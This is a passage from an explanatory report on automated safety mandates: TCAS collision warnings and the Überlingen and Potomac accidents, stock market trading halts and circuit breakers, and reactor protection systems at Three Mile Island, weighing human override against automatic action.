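TCAS II works independently of the controller. Once a second it sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, and most of them reply with their altitude. The computer calculates the distance to each aircraft from the time its reply takes. It then uses how fast that distance is shrinking to estimate how long remains until the aircraft is closest.

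Pilots normally get two warnings. A traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") comes 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude, and gives them time to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. It gives a spoken instruction, such as "climb, climb", and displays the vertical speed the pilot should reach.

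The instructions are always vertical, because the antenna cannot measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough to select between a left and a right turn. The computer projects both a climb and a descent, based on a pilot who takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of a g to 1,500 feet per minute. It selects whichever direction leaves the larger gap, then the smallest change in vertical speed that gives enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units exchange their selections by data link so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units select a climb at the same moment, the one with the lower transponder address keeps its selection and the other switches.

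Suppose two jets at the same altitude are flying head-on at 450 knots each. They are closing at 900 knots, or a nautical mile every four seconds, so a resolution advisory 35 seconds before impact comes when they are almost nine nautical miles apart. If both crews' reactions match those programmed into the computer, one jet will have climbed about 710 feet and the other will have descended as far by the time they pass, leaving about 1,400 feet between them.

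Doing the opposite of an advisory is more dangerous than ignoring it. If one crew ignores its advisory, the other crew's maneuver still leaves a gap of 710 feet. But if the first crew does the opposite, both jets climb or descend together and the gap is zero.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing 757 and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling both. Managers at the Swiss air traffic service had for years tolerated one controller working alone during quiet hours of the night while the other rested, according to the German investigators' findings on Aviation Safety Network.

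Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, they received a TCAS advisory to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory. In the Tupolev's cockpit, one crew member pointed out the instruction to climb, another answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew descended.

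The two aircraft descended together, never more than 100 feet apart vertically, while the advisories strengthened to "increase climb" and "increase descent". The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent to the controller 13 seconds before impact. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS II can reverse its instructions when an encounter gets worse. A reversal would probably have saved both aircraft, because each crew would have received an instruction it was likely to follow, but no reversal came. Kuchar and Drumm explain that only the Tupolev's unit could start one, because the Tupolev had the lower transponder address. Until the last few seconds, that unit kept predicting a safe outcome based on a climb the crew were not flying.

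Giving the Boeing priority would not have helped either, because the software did not allow a reversal when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically. This limit was meant to prevent reversals just as two aircraft crossed in altitude.

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated from monitoring data that similar failures to reverse happened in Europe more than 50 times a year and could cause a collision every four years. Researchers it funded proposed that the software should check whether an aircraft was moving as instructed. Version 7.1, now compulsory in Europe, includes better reversal logic.

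### How the rules left the conflict open

International rules did not rank the collision warning above the controller's instruction. ICAO wrote in a letter on TCAS, the collision warning system, that its rules of the air recognised TCAS as an aid to the pilot in command "in choosing the best course of action". The rules also left the captain responsible for avoiding a collision, including by manoeuvres based on an advisory. One captain could read this as a reason to follow the advisory at once, and another as a reason to weigh it against the controller's instruction.

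The German investigators called the regulations and manuals "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports their concern that ambiguity in ICAO's rules had led national regulators and equipment manufacturers to set different procedures. The warning system depends on the two crews doing opposite things, so it cannot work reliably if their manuals differ on whether to obey it or the controller. The investigators also criticised the Tupolev's pilots, and courts later dealt with liability.

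International procedures now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) "even if there is a conflict between the RA and an ATC instruction", according to a guide produced by IATA, the airlines' trade association, with Eurocontrol. Pilots must also disengage the autopilot, tell the controller immediately if they are departing from an instruction, and return to their assigned level once the conflict is over.

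The main argument for following TCAS over the controller is coordination. A controller does not automatically know which way TCAS has told each crew to go, and has little time to find out. TCAS may also have more accurate distances and altitudes than the controller.

However, its computer has no information about storms, high ground, aircraft without transponders or the controller's instructions. Kuchar and Drumm cite this as a major reason regulators certified it only as an advisory system. Pilots therefore train to follow advisories unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. British and EU law also contain this exception, which would cover a crew whose aircraft could not climb without stalling, but not one that simply trusted the controller more.

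American regulations permit pilots to follow a collision advisory over a controller's instruction, but an airline's own procedures may require it. PSA Airlines, for example, adopted FAA guidance that its pilots should respond to an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction.

### How often pilots comply

Many pilots do not respond as the system assumes. From June 2005 to January 2006, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used a radar sensor to record 1,725 resolution advisories around Boston. When the advisory was to climb, only 13 per cent of pilots began within five seconds and reached the required vertical speed.

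In the newest large study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace for Eurocontrol. They judged compliance in two ways. The strict method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. The more lenient method allowed for reaction time, the limits of normal acceleration, and whether the aircraft was already climbing or descending.

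| Response | Boston, climb advisories | Europe, climb (strict) | Europe, climb (lenient) | Europe, all types (strict) | Europe, all types (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 13% | 22% | 30% | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak or slow | 63% | 58% | 41% | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not separate | Not separate | 24% | Not separate | 9% |
| Opposite | 24% | 18% | 3% | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | Not separate | 3% | 3% | 5% | 4% |

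IFALPA and IFATCA, the international federations of pilots and controllers, publicised the strict figures in *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, which calls the trend alarming and asks for better recurrent training. But the finding that a third of pilots go the wrong way is probably an artefact of the strict method. Most of those cases involved instructions to level off, which pilots often receive when climbing or descending quickly towards their assigned altitude. The average vertical speed when the instruction came was above 2,100 feet per minute.

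A pilot climbing at that speed who took five seconds to react, then slowed the climb at a quarter of a g, would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds. The strict method would probably count this textbook response as opposite. Michalski and Drozdowski also suspect that the method overcounts opposite responses, but think they would need recorded data from the aircraft to be sure.

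Weak responses to climb and descend advisories are harder to explain away. By either method, at most about a third of pilots followed them fully. When pilots followed an instruction to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart, compared with 60 feet when they did the opposite. However, these averages come from only four and two cases, respectively.

Pilots sometimes have a good reason not to comply. Controllers around Boston often let pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye, and a pilot who can see the traffic may decide that the advisory is unnecessary. This probably explains some of the opposite responses there. Visual separation cannot explain much of the noncompliance at high altitude in Europe, where aircraft close faster and are harder to spot. By the strict method, pilots above 29,000 feet responded too little to 50 of 68 climb and descend advisories, and responded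 in the opposite direction to only two.

Lack of practice may also explain the weak responses. Pilots rarely fly by hand in high-altitude cruise, yet an advisory there may require an abrupt manual manoeuvre. But pilots also responded weakly at lower altitudes, and the Eurocontrol study did not investigate their reasons.

Many pilots in Europe fell short of a clear legal duty to obey the warnings. The figures also don't show that such a duty makes pilots more compliant. Pilots in Europe complied somewhat better with climb advisories than those in Boston, but the studies used different measures, and American controllers relied more on visual separation.

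### When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre

Some newer airliners, including the Airbus A350, can fly a resolution advisory on autopilot. This should remove most late and weak responses, because the autopilot does not need the five seconds that a surprised pilot may need to react. It also means leaving the autopilot on, which reverses the usual instruction to disengage it. IATA's guide allows this because it defers to airline procedures where they differ from its own.

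The pilots still have to tell the controller and check that the aircraft is moving in the right direction and fast enough. If the autopilot does not respond or the manoeuvre becomes dangerous, they have to take over by hand. Their task changes from flying to monitoring, and they may have only 15 seconds to notice that something is wrong.

This is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about, but the loss of practice is likely to be small. Over core Europe, crews received 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, roughly one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year might get one every ten years. That is too rare to keep anyone in practice, so pilots have to learn the manoeuvre in a simulator whether or not the autopilot can fly it.

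Michalski and Drozdowski did not compare advisories flown by hand with those flown on autopilot. Airlines that operate both kinds of aircraft could do so using data from their own flight recorders.

### Where the mandate stops

TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it cannot issue a resolution advisory against one that does not report its altitude. Gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder. Even airliners sometimes fly without protection, because the rules let them operate with the system out of order for up to ten days in most of Europe and three in Germany.

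In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights over core Europe, 1.4 per cent flew with no working collision-avoidance system or with it switched off. Another 0.6 per cent spent at least five minutes at or above 10,000 feet with the system in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. The researchers believe this was usually because the crew had selected the wrong setting.

The system also blocks resolution advisories near the ground. On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA collided at an altitude where the system blocks them, over the Potomac River about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died in the worst US air accident since 2001.

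The jet in the Potomac River collision had TCAS II, which worked as designed. The system blocks resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending, according to the US safety board (NTSB)'s final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The crew therefore received only a traffic advisory, which comes about 20 seconds before the closest approach at that height. They noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

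Bramble (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that PSA's procedures, which followed FAA guidance, did not allow pilots to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They were supposed to look for the other aircraft. But the captain was hand-flying the turn onto final approach and watching the runway lights and instruments. The first officer was checking that the approach was stable and probably also watching an aircraft take off from an intersecting runway. Bramble, who led the board's work on human performance, thinks the pilots would probably have taken avoiding action earlier if they had received a resolution advisory.

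The designers had blocked low-altitude advisories because, in early versions, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off triggered advisories for those coming in to land. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes this easier to prevent, but nobody changed the altitude limits. Kuchar and Drumm write that the limits are also meant to avoid advisories that conflict with hazards on the ground.

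More alerts can also make people less responsive. The NTSB cites research suggesting that 81 to 87 per cent of the conflict alerts on American controllers' screens are a nuisance. At Reagan National, controllers heard these alerts often, and one was active before the collision.

Better equipment might reduce the danger without changing TCAS II. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system and was not required to have one. In a companion presentation to Bramble's, NTSB staff reported simulations in which a system under development for helicopters cut the risk of a near collision by more than half, with the airliner's altitude limits unchanged. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a system that received other aircraft's position broadcasts could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

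Engineers finished the technical standards for ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS II for airliners, in 2018. FAA studies found that the system improved safety by 20 per cent and reduced alerts by 65 per cent, but no airline was using it at the time of the NTSB's report. European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and no rule requires airlines to switch. Airlines can meet their duty to fit a collision avoidance system with TCAS II, so the mandate itself gives them little reason to buy the new one.

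### What pilots need when no instruction comes

Without a resolution advisory, pilots have to find the other aircraft, judge whether it is a threat and decide what to do. Looking out of the window is unreliable because an aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the windscreen, which makes it hard to notice. In one model based on test flights, the chance of spotting another aircraft reached 85 per cent only 12 seconds before impact, even in daylight and at a closing speed of 120 knots. The Potomac crews were looking for each other at night against city lights, and the helicopter's pilots were wearing night vision goggles with a narrow field of view.

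The NTSB has long argued that telling pilots to look harder cannot overcome these limits. Even a crew well practised at looking out for traffic might have missed the helicopter, so the accident is poor evidence that TCAS has eroded that skill.

Pilots also need to know when TCAS will not give instructions. Investigators asked five PSA pilots, a small sample, about the altitudes at which TCAS blocks its advisories, and only one correctly gave the limit that applied to this accident. A pilot who does not know the limit could assume that traffic is not dangerous because TCAS gives no instruction to climb or descend, although the cockpit display shows "TA ONLY" when the block is active.

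The controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight. The instructor pilot said they did and asked to keep clear of it visually, but he was probably looking at another aircraft. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered such calls before he had seen the traffic, if he knew it was far away. Controllers relied on those answers when they left crews to keep themselves apart, so pilots needed to be willing to say they could not see the other aircraft, even if that slowed everyone down.

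## Trading halts that no trader can override

Unlike a pilot, who may disregard a collision warning if following it would endanger the aircraft, a stock trader cannot override a trading halt, because the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can usually still enter and cancel orders for when the market reopens.

Halts also differ from the other mandates in purpose. Stability control and autopilots act in a person's place because a machine can do the job faster or more steadily. A trading halt stops both people and computers to give people time to think. It avoids the problem Bainbridge saw in checking decisions made at machine speed, because the computer has to wait.

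### Market-wide halts

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 per cent in one day in October 1987. The current rules date from 2012, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) explains them in a filing in the Federal Register (2021). The trigger is a fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from the previous day's close.

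If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes when it reaches 5,580, a fall of 7 per cent. Trading stops for another 15 minutes at 5,220 (13 per cent), and the market closes for the day at 4,800 (20 per cent). Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close. Traders cannot avoid a halt by dealing off the exchange, because the rules cover those trades too, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020).

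The exchanges have moved the thresholds several times, usually after a bad day in the market. On 27 October 1997 a 350-point fall in the Dow triggered a 30-minute halt under the rules of the time, although the fall was only 4.54 per cent. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and 24 minutes later the index reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the SEC, the US markets regulator, concluded that the thresholds were much too low. Many people also thought that having the two so close together had added to the selling after the first halt.

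In 1998 the exchanges raised the first threshold to 10 per cent. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt. The exchanges then lowered the threshold to 7 per cent.

### How a single stock reaches a pause

A separate system, called Limit Up/Limit Down, sets a price band around each stock. The exchanges' LULD Plan gives the formula:

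price band = reference price × (1 ± percentage)

The reference price is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The percentage is 5 for most large companies' shares and 10 for most smaller companies' shares.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $25. Nobody may trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. If a fund sells heavily and the lowest asking price drops to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state", which lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise, the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five.

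The listing exchange then collects orders and holds an auction to find a single price for them. If the shares reopen at $23, the new band runs from $21.85 to $24.15. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentage doubles for large companies, so a $25 stock could trade between $22.50 and $27.50.

The band moves with the price, so it catches sudden falls but not slow ones. A stock that loses 1 per cent every five minutes could fall by a third in an afternoon without a pause. The market-wide thresholds stay fixed all day, so a slow decline can trigger them.

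### Who still has discretion

No trader can override either mechanism, but other people still have some discretion over halts. If trading in a stock becomes abnormal and its best bid or best offer is outside the price band, the listing exchange may pause trading without waiting for a limit state.

Some halts also depend on staff. During the market-wide halts of March 2020, the stock exchanges stopped trading automatically, but CME, the main US futures exchange, stopped trading in its stock index contracts by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts changed hands in that time.

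The NYSE assigns each of its stocks to a designated market maker, a firm that helps run the opening and closing auctions and must trade with its own money to keep the market orderly. Part of the opening is manual, and on 9 March 2020 this delayed the automatic halt. Connault (2020), an economist at the rival exchange IEX, found that all 135 Nasdaq-listed stocks in the S&P 500 had traded by 9:30:03, but only 200 of the 369 NYSE-listed stocks had. The index uses the previous day's closing price for any stock that has not traded, so if two-thirds of the index has fallen 8 per cent and the rest has not opened, the official fall is only 5.3 per cent. Connault calculated that up-to-date prices would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01, more than four minutes before it came.

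Exchange officials can also cancel a trade afterwards if they judge it "clearly erroneous", usually because the price was far from the stock's recent value. After the 2010 flash crash, when some shares had traded for a penny, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those just before the crash. Trades closer to the earlier price stood, so someone who had bought at 59 per cent below it kept the shares.

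Price bands should make cancellations rarer by preventing clearly erroneous trades, but an early SEC staff study of the bands found no sign that such trades had become less common. Cancellation policies also differ between markets. In March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that came through after the halts, while CME let all 4,400 late contracts stand.

### Checks before an order leaves the broker

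US law also requires automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange. Some brokers used to let customers send unchecked orders straight to the market under the broker's name. The SEC banned this in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. A broker's systems must now reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size.

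Unlike a halt, these checks act in a person's place, because nobody could read thousands of orders a second. The broker sets the limits and can change them, so the firm has a good deal of discretion even though the trader may have none. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Inadequate checks led to a heavy loss at Knight Capital, one of the largest US stockbrokers, in 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installing new software that July missed one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, and the missed server still had that function. When the market opened on 1 August, the server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in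 154 stocks and lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff had chances to prevent this, because the firm's systems sent them 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened. The firm had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

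The SEC found that Knight had no adequate automatic check at the last point before orders left the firm. Knight had relied on staff to watch its financial exposure on a screen that did not stop orders or sound an alarm when a limit was passed. The case supports Bainbridge's view that failures developing within seconds need an automatic response. It also shows how a duty to have automatic checks can fail if the firm decides what they cover. The exchanges cancelled Knight's trades only in the six stocks with the largest price swings, and the firm bore the rest of the loss.

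### The pauses of 24 August 2015

Price bands had their hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after Chinese shares fell. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities. The S&P 500 fell about 5 per cent in the first few minutes, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

Most of the securities that paused were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying the fund when it trades below that value and selling the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had paused or not yet opened, so the traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and many stopped making these trades. Some funds briefly traded at least a third below the value of their holdings. Funds that rebounded often hit the upper band and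 paused again.

Brugler and Linton (2014) found almost the opposite in Britain. In *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, they concluded that a pause may do little for trading in the stock itself but helps stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks when the market is falling. The difference may lie in how many stocks pause at once. Traders can work around one missing price, but when hundreds are missing, it is hard to value anything that depends on them.

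Exchanges later changed how stocks reopen after a pause. Under the new procedure, if the auction price would fall outside a set range, the exchange extends the pause and widens the range. In March 2020, exchange-traded products that reopened under this procedure after a market-wide halt were less likely to pause again soon after than those that reopened without it. The two groups were listed on different exchanges, so the procedure may not explain all of the difference.

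### China's four-day experiment

Critics of halts worry most about the *magnet effect*. A trader who expects the market to close may sell early for fear of being unable to sell during the halt, and if enough traders do this, their selling triggers the halt.

China introduced market-wide trading halts on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5 per cent by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, but the index reached the 7 per cent limit and the market had closed for the day by 1:33. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, so the market was open for less than 15 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the system the next day, after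 it had been in use for four trading days.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested for a magnet effect in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using second-by-second prices of stock index futures, which are contracts that track an index. As the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, but a further fall in price did not become more likely and ordinary volatility did not rise. Traders also demanded more immediate trades, while the supply of standing orders to meet them hardly changed. They found no link between nearness to the threshold and jumps in a period without circuit breakers when the index had also fallen far enough to have triggered one.

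That comparison makes the result more convincing, but the data cover only four days with the rule in force. China's central bank set a noticeably weaker exchange rate for the yuan on the morning of 7 January, and investors were expecting a ban on share sales by large shareholders to expire. Both could have made people want to sell, so Jian and colleagues' claim that there was no major economic news in that period is doubtful.

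Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market. They found that the halts made prices slower to adjust to new information and contributed to volatility.

The design probably made matters worse. Once trading resumed after a 5 per cent fall, the index had to lose only another two percentage points before nobody could sell for the rest of the day. The US had made a similar mistake in 1997, when its thresholds were also close together. Its present rules set the thresholds for the first and second halts six percentage points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

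### The four US halts of March 2020

The present US thresholds first triggered a halt at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when they triggered four in ten days, all at the 7 per cent level.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

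A working group of exchanges and industry advisers studied these events at the SEC's request and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Second-to-second price swings had been larger than on other volatile days that spring, but they fell to a similar level after trading resumed. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. In the half-hour afterwards, more stocks hit their upper price bands than their lower ones.

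The exchanges were judging a system they run themselves. Trading is also usually most volatile just after the market opens, so it might well have calmed down without the three early halts.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* addresses this problem with difference-in-differences, the method Scott and colleagues applied to truck accidents. Immediately after trading resumed, the halts made prices more volatile and widened the gap between buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive. But they also increased trading volume, particularly purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. The study concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market despite making conditions worse at first.

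That is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. But a market-wide halt stops every US stock at once, so researchers have no unaffected US stocks for comparison. If they use other days or other markets instead, they have to assume that trading would have gone the same way without the halt.

### Why the magnet effect is hard to settle

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a trading halt. In the model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares. They cannot sell during a halt, however bad the news, so they have to reduce their borrowing before it starts. Investors who are more pessimistic then set the price. As the market nears the threshold, prices become much more volatile, trading increases and a halt becomes more likely.

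Evidence from March 2020 seems to count against a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches. Just before the four halts that month, traders on average held back from aggressive orders. The working group also saw no sign of a magnet effect. On 11 March, the index fell 6.07 per cent without reaching the threshold for a halt, and after each of the four halts it fell further without reaching the next threshold, 13 per cent. In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee had cited China's experience in recommending a return to a 10 per cent threshold. The one subcommittee member who later joined the working group agreed that the new data did not support that recommendation.

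But this was a poor test of the model. On 9 March, a large fund tracking the S&P 500 had already fallen 7 per cent by about 9:10, before the market opened, and on 12 March the official index was also catching up with overnight losses. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, so nobody had time to rush during normal trading. The market approached the threshold gradually during the day only on 18 March, and one day is too little evidence to settle the question.

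Another weakness in the working group's evidence is that the 13 per cent threshold would only have triggered a second 15-minute halt. Traders had much less reason to fear that than Chinese traders had to fear being locked in until the next day. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which closes the market for the day. The magnet effect should be strongest there, but the US market has never come close to a 20 per cent fall under the present rules.

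Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the same prices. In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, Kodres thought that prices had fallen faster as they neared the threshold in March 2020, and took this as a sign of a magnet effect. But prices may fall faster in a panic for other reasons, and a simple chart cannot show what would have happened without the rule.

Chen and colleagues tested their model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, and the results broadly matched its predictions, according to MIT Sloan. Earlier research is mixed. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, point out that most of it concerns individual stocks or futures because market-wide halts are so rare.

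A halt could both pull prices towards its threshold beforehand and calm the market afterwards. Most of the favourable evidence from 2020 covers the period after trading resumed, whereas the harm the model predicts occurs mainly while prices are falling towards the threshold. The magnet effect seems most likely where the thresholds are close together and the last one shuts the market for a long time, as in China. There is much less reason to expect a strong effect at the 7 per cent threshold in the US.

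### Korea's record year

The US thresholds are high enough that even a severe fall may not halt trading. On 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell about 6 per cent without triggering a halt. The following Monday, Japan's exchange briefly suspended trading in stock index futures.

South Korea has had far more halts. On 6 November 2026, its main index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8 per cent within three minutes of the opening, and the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The exchange halts trading again if the fall reaches 15 per cent and closes the market for the day at 20 per cent, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

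Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which stops computers and lets people carry on. If KOSPI futures move 5 per cent and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading in that direction for five minutes. Program trading means large orders that computers send for many shares at once. Individual investors can still trade as usual. By late September 2026, the exchange had used the sidecar 49 times on the KOSPI that year, compared with 26 times in 2008, during the financial crisis, Im (2026) reports in *Do Korea's sidecars still work?*

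Critics cited in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) say that investors may rush to place orders before the suspension, and that orders build up during it and flood in afterwards. On 28 and 29 July, the exchange suspended program selling, but prices kept falling until a full halt followed. The US dropped its own version in 1999 after the SEC found that such halts could interfere with how prices are set.

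A fixed threshold will stop trading more often in a volatile year, so frequent use does not show that the sidecar has failed. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee that some fall was inevitable after the market had overheated. A five-minute pause can hardly prevent such a fall, and nobody knows whether prices would have dropped faster without it.

But Korea's record gives researchers many more cases than the four US halts. They could compare days when the move in futures just reached 5 per cent with days when it just fell short. This would help to show what happens after a suspension, though not whether traders had rushed to sell before it.

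In Hong Kong, when a major stock moves too far in five minutes, trading isn't halted but is restricted to a fixed price range for the next five. Traders get some time to reconsider and can still sell, which should weaken the motive to rush.

### Whether people use the time

A computer needs far less than fifteen minutes to run an auction. Connault saw some signs that people stepped in during the fifteen-minute halt of 9 March 2020, such as large numbers of orders disappearing at once for no visible reason. However, many traders also seemed to have programmed their systems to handle a halt. Connault thought only the traders themselves could say whether the pause was useful.

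Halts can help even if nobody changes their mind. Kodres notes that halts give exchanges time to process a backlog of trades and give clearing houses time to collect money from members with losses. Clearing houses guarantee that both sides of a trade pay.

US traders, like pilots with collision warnings, had little chance to practise their response. The last market-wide halt before March 2020 was in October 1997, so many had never worked through one. The working group reported some confusion at the first halt in March 2020 because exchanges had different rules on entering orders and reopening. Stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt, which the group attributed partly to experience, though every stock had also been trading that day before the halt.

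Sifat and Mohamad describe an argument that halts may also lead well-informed traders to follow prices less closely, because they know a halt will alert them to trouble. This behavioural adaptation might leave the market with fewer willing buyers before a halt. Nobody appears to have tested whether working under halts makes traders worse at judging a falling market for themselves.

### What traders on the floor still added

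The best evidence on what human traders contribute comes from the closure of the NYSE's trading floor in March 2020, which was unrelated to trading halts. Computers handle most trading, but brokers and market makers still work face to face on the floor. The exchange's parent company decided to close the floor after several exchange employees tested positive for Covid-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). Trading went fully electronic on 23 March, and the floor partly reopened on 26 May.

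*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE stocks with similar stocks that the floor's closure did not affect. Without the floor, the gap between buying and selling prices widened for NYSE stocks relative to the others, and their prices moved further from the researchers' estimates of fair value. These pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 per cent, according to UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots*.

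The halts are unlikely to explain this result. All four stopped both groups of stocks, and the last was on 18 March, five days before the floor closed. The partly manual openings may have made the halts more disruptive for NYSE stocks. If so, trading in those stocks would have looked worse while the floor was still open, and the study would have understated what the floor added.

Brogaard and colleagues used two partial reopenings, which brought back the trading floor in different ways, to work out why the floor mattered. They concluded that people pass on useful information when they meet in person. Roesch adds that clients can give a floor broker some freedom in how to carry out an order, and that this improves the results.

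Many brokers and market makers kept working from elsewhere when the floor closed, so the study measures the value of having them together on the floor, which may be less than their full contribution. The closure of about two months was also too short to reveal much skill decay. The study shows that floor traders still added something after decades of automation, but not whether they had become better or worse at the job.

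## Reactor safety systems that operators may not switch off early

Engineers design reactors so that machines carry out the first steps of an emergency response alone, which gives the operators time to think. Trading halts give people that time by stopping the market, but nobody can stop a reactor's heat that way. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American operators have had instructions not to switch those machines off early. They must also rehearse accidents and pass an operating test every year.

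### How a reactor shuts itself down

US design rules require a protection system that detects an accident and starts the response without an operator. In a pressurised water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, several separate sensors measure each important quantity, such as the pressure of the cooling water. If at least two of them read beyond the limit, the system typically cuts power to the mechanisms holding the control rods above the core. The rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds.

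After a shutdown, the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive material left by the reaction is still decaying. This heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and still around 1 per cent two hours later, which is enough to melt the core if the water drains away. If the pressure falls too low, which suggests a leak, the protection system starts pumps that force more water into the reactor. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down when the pressure reached 2,355 pounds per square inch (psi), and the emergency pumps started when it fell to 1,600 psi.

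The engineering standard for these systems, IEEE 603, requires an automatic safety action to run to completion once it has begun. In practice, the action is complete when the valves are open and the pumps are running, even if the accident is far from over. Operators can then stop the equipment by a deliberate action.

### Why the operators cut back the water

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam, and about ten seconds into the accident the reactor shut itself down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. Instruments in the control room showed it as closed, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

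The emergency pumps started after two minutes, as designed. According to the timeline in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), the operators stopped one pump about two and a half minutes later and a second six minutes after that. They soon restarted a pump, but ran the emergency supply only on and off from then on.

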